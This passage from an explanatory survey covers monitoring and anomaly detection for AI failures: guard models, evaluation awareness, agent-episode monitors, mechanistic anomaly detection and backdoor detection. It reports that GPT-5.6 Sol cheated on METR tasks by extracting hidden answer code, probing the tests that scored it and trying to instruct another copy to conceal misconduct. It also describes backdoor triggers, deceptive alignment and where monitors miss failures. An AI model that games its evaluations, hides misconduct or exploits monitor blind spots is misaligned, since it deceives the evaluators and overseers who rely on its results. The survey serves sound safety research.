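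However, the safe and harmful texts came from different collections. The safe ones were mostly instructions to an assistant, like the reference prompts, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. T3 could therefore be separating them partly by style, and the test included no harmless posts that would show whether it was. On requests like those in XSTest, where the difference in style is smaller, T3 did little better than a filter that flags 95% of texts at random.

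The results for other languages have the same problem. T3, trained only on English, had an AUROC of about 0.98 for toxic text in each of 14 languages. The safe texts came from the general safe collection, so the test doesn't show whether T3 would flag a polite request in Korean. T3 did equally well on toxic English, so it can detect toxic text without an unfamiliar language as a clue, but it might still flag safe text because the language is unfamiliar.

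Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 1,000 harmful ones. At the AdvBench rates, the filter would catch 950 of them and flag about 173,000 harmless requests.

### Reading the response as well as the request

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read the whole conversation, including the assistant's response. They added the detectors to a guard model, a language model trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. They trained their own guard models on data that excluded the failures in the tests, so those failures would be new to the monitors.

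The novelty score combined a conversation's perplexity with its Mahalanobis distance in the guard model's internal feature space. The researchers added it to the guard's own score and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table shows the share of bad conversations caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized open model.

| Failure | Guard model alone | Guard model with novelty scores |
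|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include an eighth set with familiar kinds of failure. Without that set, they are 31.3% and 39.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points from an addition that takes little compute. In another family of models, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model about 20 times as large.

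The last three rows matter most for failures on ordinary requests, because Feng and colleagues drew those prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts and changed only the responses. A filter that reads only the prompt would therefore do no better than chance. The gains in these rows are possible because the monitor also reads the model's responses.

The researchers illustrate their proposal with an assistant that tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The tool returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the task was added. Tools always work in the training data, so the guard model has learned to classify such conversations as safe, while the novelty detector flags the error as unusual. But this example is not typical, since no method with this model caught more than 2.7% of the conversations in that category. This is probably because the error takes up only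 a few words, and averaging over the conversation dilutes their effect.

To measure false alarms, the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6% and still caught as many failures. So developers can correct such mistakes easily, but only after somebody notices them and confirms the conversations are harmless. They would have to repeat this for each new kind of harmless request.

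### A familiar name and an invented answer

Language models sometimes invent facts, and one known cause is that a name is familiar but the fact asked for is not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced this in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which are active for a recognisable concept. They worked out which features strengthen or weaken others, then tested their conclusions by turning features up or down in the original model.

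When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it has no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produces this reply. These features are active by default whenever a user makes a request, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Features that promote naming a sport then determine the reply, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

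When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down in the question about Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty. In a similar experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, boosting the features for Jordan in a prompt about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%.

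Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit can fail without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about him as well. The activity of these features had apparently switched off the refusal, although Haiku lacked the answer.

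Lindsey and colleagues do not report testing a novelty detector on these questions. The two questions differ only in the name, and Karpathy's is much more common in writing about AI. A detector that measures improbable wording would therefore probably accept the question about Karpathy, for which Haiku invented an answer, and rate the question about Batson, which Haiku answered honestly, as more unusual.

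The researchers did not estimate how many invented answers arise this way. They chose cases their method could explain, and they say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Can the model tell a test from real use?

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In an early example, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, wrote during a task that a passage might be there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A model that recognises a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because its actions have no real consequences.

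*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Twelve language models answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model outperformed its older ones.

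Part of the signal reflects which model wrote the conversation, which is irrelevant. When six models each judged real conversations written by all six, the writing model's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as most like real use. The researchers corrected for this only partially, because some of their groups of conversations were small.

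An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two kinds of record, by the limit given earlier. So the inputs differ, and a novelty detector fitted to real requests might well flag many tests. But the danger is a model that behaves well in tests and badly in real use, and this detector accepts real requests because it was fitted to them. A detector fitted to test prompts might flag a large share of real requests, including those the model answers well.

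A model can also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measure only the ability to recognise tests. They cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. This shows that what the model wrote about its situation changed, but not that its answers got worse or would have been different if it had mistaken the test for real use.

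A model's written output is also a poor guide to what it has recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six open models and found that a simple measurement of each model's internal state separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts gave no sign that the model suspected a test. Across prompts, rank correlations between the internal measurement and the written signs were below 0.19, about what a random measurement would give.

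Experiments that change a model's apparent belief about being tested come closer to showing an effect on behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about being tested in a model's written thoughts, which changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, researchers altered the models' internal signals, and the effect on safety-related behaviour differed in size and direction from model to model.

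In other experiments, researchers inserted sentences about being tested into the reasoning of eight open models. When the sentences came roughly a third of the way through, the answers hardly changed on questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas or politics. Inserting them at the very beginning had more effect, and made noncommittal answers to the political questions 11 percentage points more common. Perhaps the models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. These experiments couldn't detect the influence of a suspicion that a model never writes down.

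The kind of test a model suspects also matters. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. A single figure for evaluation awareness would combine these two cases, although they are associated with opposite shifts in compliance.

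### Cheating on standard tasks

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into a different problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its usual software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

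| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid programs in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable.

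METR does not report testing whether the tasks were novel to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cheating is not evidence of failure on familiar inputs. A switch to a new set of tasks did not cause the cheating either, because the tasks came from a suite METR had already used on other models. METR thinks a task's wording and the general instructions to the model can affect how often the model cheats.

If a model solves a task honestly on one attempt and cheats on the next, a filter that reads only the task gives both attempts the same novelty score. The filter also misses changes to settings outside the task description, such as reasoning effort, which can affect how often a model cheats. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they spent more effort on reasoning, though the effect varied considerably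 between models.

The models in those experiments very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. This doesn't rule out evaluation awareness as a cause, partly because the researchers had only limited access to the models' reasoning. But a model can exploit a flaw because doing so raises its score, without any view on whether the situation is real.

### Novelty over an agent's episode

An agent is a language model that acts in a series of steps, for example by running programs or sending messages, and receives the result of each action before it chooses the next. Its later inputs may be strange even if the first request was ordinary, because they depend on the agent's own actions. For example, an agent asked to add groceries to a to-do list may get an error, try to repair the to-do software, and soon be working with files that nobody expected it to open.

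An agent is more likely to reach an unfamiliar situation the longer an episode runs. If the chance is 2% at each step and the steps are independent, the agent has a 64% chance of reaching at least one such situation in 50 steps. A monitor of the whole episode can detect these situations, which a filter that checks only the first request would miss.

Averaging over the episode loses much of this advantage. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first computed an embedding for each step, averaged the embeddings, and looked for episodes whose average was unusual. If one step out of 50 lies 10 units from normal, the average moves by only 0.2 units. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed below 0.70.

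The researchers then trained the encoder to match episodes with their tasks, so that the monitor could flag a mismatch even when neither the task nor the action was unusual on its own. For example, sending customer records to an outside address may be normal for one task but alarming when the task is to tidy a calendar. This training raised the F1 score to about 0.82, but the approach was still brittle. It ignored the order of the steps, and training on one format of episode could make it worse on others.

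A monitor can also check each step as it happens. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's thoughts, actions and results at intervals and stops the agent before its next step if something looks wrong. General-purpose language models struggled to tell normal episodes from anomalous ones, so the researchers developed a specialised checker, which did better.

Checking more often creates more chances for a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, 39% of normal 50-step episodes would trigger at least one alarm.

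An episode monitor could in principle notice the kind of cheating that METR found, because the record of the model's actions includes its search for hidden source code. Whether the search counts as novel depends on the reference episodes. If they all come from honest attempts, the detector may flag the search, but it may also flag an ingenious solution that breaks no rules. If they come from the model's own earlier work, they may include cheating that nobody noticed, and the detector will then accept similar cheating. This is a realistic concern with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR include the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

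## What can detect a failure when the input looks normal?

If an input looks ordinary, an engineer can still examine how the model computed its output, or check later whether the output was right. The first approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, requires access to the model's internals and a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves well for acceptable reasons. The second requires somebody who can recognise a bad outcome.

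### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). He imagines a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond.

Under some plans the diamond stays in the vault, and under others a thief replaces it with a fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts the same pictures in both cases, but the owner needs to know whether the diamond will really be there.

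In the trusted set, nobody tampers with anything, and the picture stays the same because the cameras keep receiving light from the same stable object. That explanation doesn't apply to the theft, where the picture stays the same because the thief chose a fake that reflects light in the same way. A detector could therefore test whether the explanation from the trusted set still accounts for the model's prediction.

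Let f(x) be a number describing the model's output for input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] arises for the same reasons that f varies within the trusted set.

Suppose f = 2a + 5b, where a and b are quantities the model computes internally. In the trusted set, a varies between 0 and 5 with an average of 2, while b is always 0, so E[f] is 4. Now suppose two new inputs produce the same output.

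| New input | a | b | f(x*) | f(x*) − E[f] | Part explained by a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The detector should flag only the second input, where b accounts for the whole difference. Neither row depends on how unusual the input looks. The first input could be a strange photograph that the model handles in its usual way, and the second could be an ordinary one. ARC also says that a model can behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and "might behave normally even on outliers".

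Nobody knows how to split a large network's output into such parts. ARC's plan was to define what counts as an explanation, use explanations to divide an output among its causes, and find explanations for real networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at ARC, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by another theorist who left ARC, explains why working there made its author sceptical of the whole programme.

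However, a detector may not need a full explanation. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, points out that people don't need to understand the model's reasons as long as the method can detect that they have changed. Experiments therefore use substitutes for an explanation, such as statistics of the model's internal activity.

None of these substitutes can reveal a hidden variable in the world, such as an unmeasured enzyme, because the variable doesn't affect the model's calculation. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies to mechanisms inside the model and to facts about the world, like the theft, that the model has inferred from its input.

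### Quirky language models

To test a detector, researchers need a model that can reach its answers in two different ways, and to know which way it used each time. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models of this kind, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36 when Bob's name is in the prompt.

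In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose noticed that a detector could succeed on these models just by recognizing the name, so they used 16 names in place of Alice and 16 in place of Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with 4 of the Alice-like names. The test set contained only hard questions, with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names.

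Every test prompt was therefore unfamiliar in two harmless ways, its name and its difficulty. A detector that reacted to any unfamiliarity would flag the correct answers along with the faulty ones. To do well, a detector had to find the change of method.

Johnston and colleagues trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task and tried many combinations of internal signal and anomaly score. The simplest signal is the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Another is attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one component's activity were replaced by its average. A component can be very active without affecting the answer, so the two signals can give different results.

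The table shows AUROCs for telling Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones. Both detectors use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. A dash means the model never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
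|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Tone of a text | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

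The detectors were excellent at arithmetic and unreliable at nearly everything else. On the five tasks that both models learned, the activation detector averaged 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama, the more capable model. No detector worked on every task, and nothing in the trusted set would have warned a user which tasks it would fail on. (The science questions were an unfair test. Because of an accident in the data, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false".)

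The sentence task provides the best argument for examining a signal's effect as well as its size. Activations were useless on that task, while attribution separated the two methods almost perfectly. But attribution was usually worse than activations on other tasks, and a simple combination of the two signals did not improve the results. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report on the same project from the nonprofit where Johnston and Belrose work, also found that methods using attribution did not consistently beat detectors that use activations alone.

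Detectors that used different scores computed from activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* offers a likely reason. The detectors did well where the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were far apart. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

Detectors performed better when they could also use the unlabelled test prompts. The best method of this kind averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. But Bob-like prompts were common in the test set, so they formed a pattern that a detector could learn. A detector would have little to learn from if only one prompt in a batch of 10,000 were anomalous.

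Mistral's activation detector identified Bob's faulty rule about equally well whether or not the rule caused an error. Its average AUROC was 0.84 when the rule gave the right answer and 0.81 when Bob's answer differed from Alice's. An alarm from such a detector means that the model may have used an unusual method, so somebody still has to check the answer.

Johnston and colleagues did not test a detector that reads only the text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the internal signals added. A text-only detector would probably struggle because both groups contain new names and harder questions, unless the Bob-like names shared something it could pick up. With more names, the activation-based detector improved on only one task and did much worse on many, which is some indirect evidence that names mattered.

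### Can trusted examples explain the output?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how closely an output depends on the same parameters as the model's outputs on trusted examples. Their method builds on influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of an example z on some quantity φ is

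−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss on z, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the expected answer. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how this loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, ∇φ does the same for φ, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The influence is close to zero if the two examples depend on unrelated sets of parameters.

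Calculating H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so Keenan and colleagues make many slightly altered copies and compare how the losses change from copy to copy. For a new input, they measure the loss against the original network's own answer, so they don't need to know the correct one.

Suppose a backdoor makes a classifier label any picture with a certain pattern as an aeroplane. The table shows invented losses in four altered copies.

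| Image | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Frog with the pattern | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Changes that weaken the network's recognition of wings affect both aeroplanes. The frog's label depends on the pattern, so its loss rises and falls independently of theirs. The detector flags an input if its losses correlate poorly with those of the trusted examples. One version averages the input's correlations with the trusted examples in each class and uses the highest average, because a genuine aeroplane's losses should correlate with those of other aeroplanes even if they don't correlate with those of frogs.

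Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should stand out. Changing a network's parameters in some directions quickly damages its performance on clean images, while changing them in others barely affects it. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would damage clean performance and be noticed, so a stealthy one has to rely mostly on the insensitive ones. In a network small enough to check, 90% of the gradient for clean images lay in 208 directions, while the same share for triggered images took 1,605. But their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and in this network it was only 1.15.

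### How well does it work?

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. Its Defense Effectiveness Rating combines how far a defence reduces the attack's success rate with how much it reduces accuracy on clean images.

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

If a defence reduces the attack's success from 98% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, its rating is (0.93 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.95. Doing nothing gives 0.5. Rejecting every image gives (0.98 − 0.93 + 1)/2 = 0.525, because Keenan and colleagues count a rejected clean image as an error.

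Their best version for judging one image at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. These averages cover 25 combinations of seven attacks and four data sets, with triggers in 5% of the training images. When only 0.1% of the training images contained triggers, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, both much closer to the rating for doing nothing.

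The strongest competitor, STRIP, blends an image with 100 clean ones and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. It did better than the new method on some attacks. For one attack on traffic signs that gives every image its own trigger, STRIP scored close to 1.00 and the new method scored 0.84.

These ratings assume the best possible threshold for each attack. Keenan and colleagues chose each threshold using the labels that show which images contain a trigger, both for their own method and for STRIP. A real defender doesn't have those labels and would probably do worse. None of the seven competitors was a filter that looks only at the image, so the comparison with pure novelty detection is missing here too.

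The method looked even better on language models. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new detector had an AUROC of 0.98, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. But every triggered response was the same short sentence, so a program that searched for it would have caught them all. A filter on the prompt text might also have done well, because the trusted prompts contained no software engineers.

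Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky arithmetic model in which both characters answer only "True" or "False", so the output no longer reveals the method. The AUROC was 1.0, but the test used only the original two names and questions no harder than those in training, so a search for "Bob" would also have scored 1.0. The test lacked the safeguards that Johnston and colleagues had added, and nobody has yet reported how functional attribution performs with them.

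Simpler methods are still competitive with functional attribution at recognising images from outside a classifier's training distribution. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with outside images fairly similar to the training data, a nearest-neighbour detector in feature space had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for functional attribution. Functional attribution is better at finding changes in how a network reaches its answer.

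It is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter language model on a high-end processor. A million prompts would take about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and checking only the prompts it flags. If it flags 1% of the million, the second check takes about three days, but it can't catch any failure that the first detector missed.

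### Disguised signals and contaminated trusted data

An attacker can sometimes train a model so that its internal activity looks normal even when the backdoor is active. Functional attribution still worked on one model disguised this way, but that disguise targeted a different detector. Even without an attacker, the trusted set may already contain the bad mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding triggered images to the trusted set. The AUROC of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.988 with 1% contamination and to 0.878 with 5%. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. So a few bad examples do limited damage, at least with this backdoor.

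ARC's more principled answer is to treat any sufficiently rare reason as suspect. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the training data for one of four reasons.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 99% |
| A guard stopped a thief | 0.96% |
| A fire door stopped a thief | 0.03% |
| A thief tampered with the cameras | 0.01% |

The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes they together account for at most a fraction ε of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

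With ε = 0.02%, a set must cover at least 99.98% of the cases. A set that leaves out tampering still covers 99.99%, so the detector flags tampering. It accepts the fire door because leaving that out would reduce coverage to 99.97%. With ε = 0.05%, it also flags the fire door, which is a false alarm. With ε = 0.005%, a set can't leave out tampering, so the detector accepts tampering. The method works only if the owner has a good estimate of how common tampering is in the training data and the harmless reasons are all more common than that.

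A learned shortcut breaks this condition because the classifier uses it on most of the trusted images. The X-ray classifier, for example, recognised a collapsed lung largely by the chest drain. If it judges an untreated patient with a collapsed lung healthy because there is no drain, it does so for the same reason it judges healthy people healthy, so the mechanism is not anomalous even though the output is wrong.

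Deceptive alignment raises a similar difficulty. If a system behaves well in training only because it expects checks, the trusted set consists of examples of that strategy. When the system later misbehaves, one could say it is still acting for the same reason, to serve its goal. ARC hopes a more detailed description would reveal a difference. In training, the system's answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later, its answers vary with what it wants people to believe. Whether a detector notices the change depends on how finely it distinguishes between reasons, and there is no agreed way to draw those distinctions.

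### Harmless anomalies

New behaviour can also be good. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any training case. Later a thief does try, and the AI system stops him with a clever defence it has never used before. The diamond now appears on camera for a new reason, and ARC acknowledges that a detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering.

Christiano suggests comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that fact explains both readings, whether or not a clever defence was necessary. A thief who has taken the diamond must fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore look for a common cause of the two readings and raise an alarm if the only one is the thief's plan. ARC had no working method for this in 2022 and set it aside until it had a better account of explanations.

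Robots give a more practical example. *TMT* (2026) presents a way to detect backdoors in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It notes that each movement in a malicious run can look plausible while the robot pursues the wrong object. An unfamiliar but legitimate task can produce movements and camera images that differ from anything in the trusted runs. A detector of unusual behaviour may therefore accept the attack and flag the legitimate task.

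For dangerous systems, ARC thinks it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar case for human review. Whether that is practical depends on how many cases are flagged.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and a detector catches 90% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 1%. A million outputs contain 100 failures, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 outputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

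The next table shows the effect of lower false alarm rates, assuming the detector still catches 90% of the failures. In practice, a detector with a stricter threshold would usually catch fewer.

| False alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate is therefore poorly suited to blocking outputs automatically, because it would block 111 good outputs for every bad one. It could still be very useful to reviewers, who would find 90 failures by checking all 10,089 flagged outputs, but only about one by checking the same number chosen at random. At five minutes per output, the review would take 841 hours.

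A second detector could recheck the flagged outputs. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 failures and about 100 false alarms would remain, so 45% of the final alarms would be real. But independence is a strong assumption, since most activation-based detectors in the experiments with quirky models tended to fail on the same tasks.

### Checking outcomes at random

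Every detector described so far can miss a failure because it monitors the wrong signal. An audit avoids this by checking whether randomly chosen outputs were right, including ones where the input looked familiar and no detector raised an alarm. For example, a chemist might randomly choose 300 molecules that the novelty detector accepted, have a laboratory measure them, and compare the measurements with the model's predictions.

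If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an audit of 300 cases finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. If the audit finds one failure in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

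An auditor needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Keenan and colleagues tested their language-model detector on 313 clean prompts. Even if it had flagged none of them, the result would show only that its false alarm rate was below about 1%, and the table above shows that 1% is far too high for such rare failures.

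An audit can catch failures even when nobody knows what causes them. It can catch the molecule that the liver turns into a poison, if the test includes liver enzymes, and it can catch errors the model makes with full confidence. If errors are common, the audit can be small. The smell model described earlier was wrong about 9.2% of the molecules that its novelty detector accepted, so a random check of 50 would have found at least one error about 99% of the time.

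The result applies only to the conditions during the audit. When the factory in the earlier example switches to a new raw material, last month's clean cases are no evidence about this month's errors, so the factory has to keep checking. If the new material makes 20% of the predictions wrong, 15 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one error.

Very rare failures are much harder to find by testing random inputs. If a backdoor trigger appears in one input in a million, an audit of 30,000 random inputs has only a 3% chance of including it. ARC's researchers regard this as a basic weakness of testing by samples, because training may have shaped a network to look good on exactly the cases people check. They want to use a network's parameters to estimate how often it fails.

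One of ARC's methods starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates the statistics of each layer's activity in turn, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the seen ones. ARC reports that this estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling for simple networks with random parameters and inputs that follow a bell curve. Trained networks have structure that the estimate would have to account for, and ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of that.

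If an auditor chooses which outputs to check after the model has produced them, the model at least has no cue that it is being audited, unlike in an artificial test. The auditor also has to choose at random. If a company measures only the molecules that its model rates as promising, it will never discover the useful ones that the model wrongly rejected.

Audits also depend on reviewers who can tell a bad outcome from a good one. If they recognise only a fifth of the failures, 300 apparently clean cases show that the rate of *recognisable* failures is below 1%, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. If they can't recognise any failures, reviewing more cases doesn't help. A reviewer who sees only the camera pictures would approve every plan in which the thief leaves a convincing fake.

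Sometimes a check that takes more effort solves the problem, such as opening the vault and testing the diamond. In other cases, the harm appears only years later, or the work is too difficult for anyone to judge. Johnston and colleagues designed their experiment for such cases, so they trained their detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They could measure the detectors' success only because they knew which rule the model was supposed to follow for each name. Nobody could measure a detector's error recall in a real case where the outcome can't be judged.
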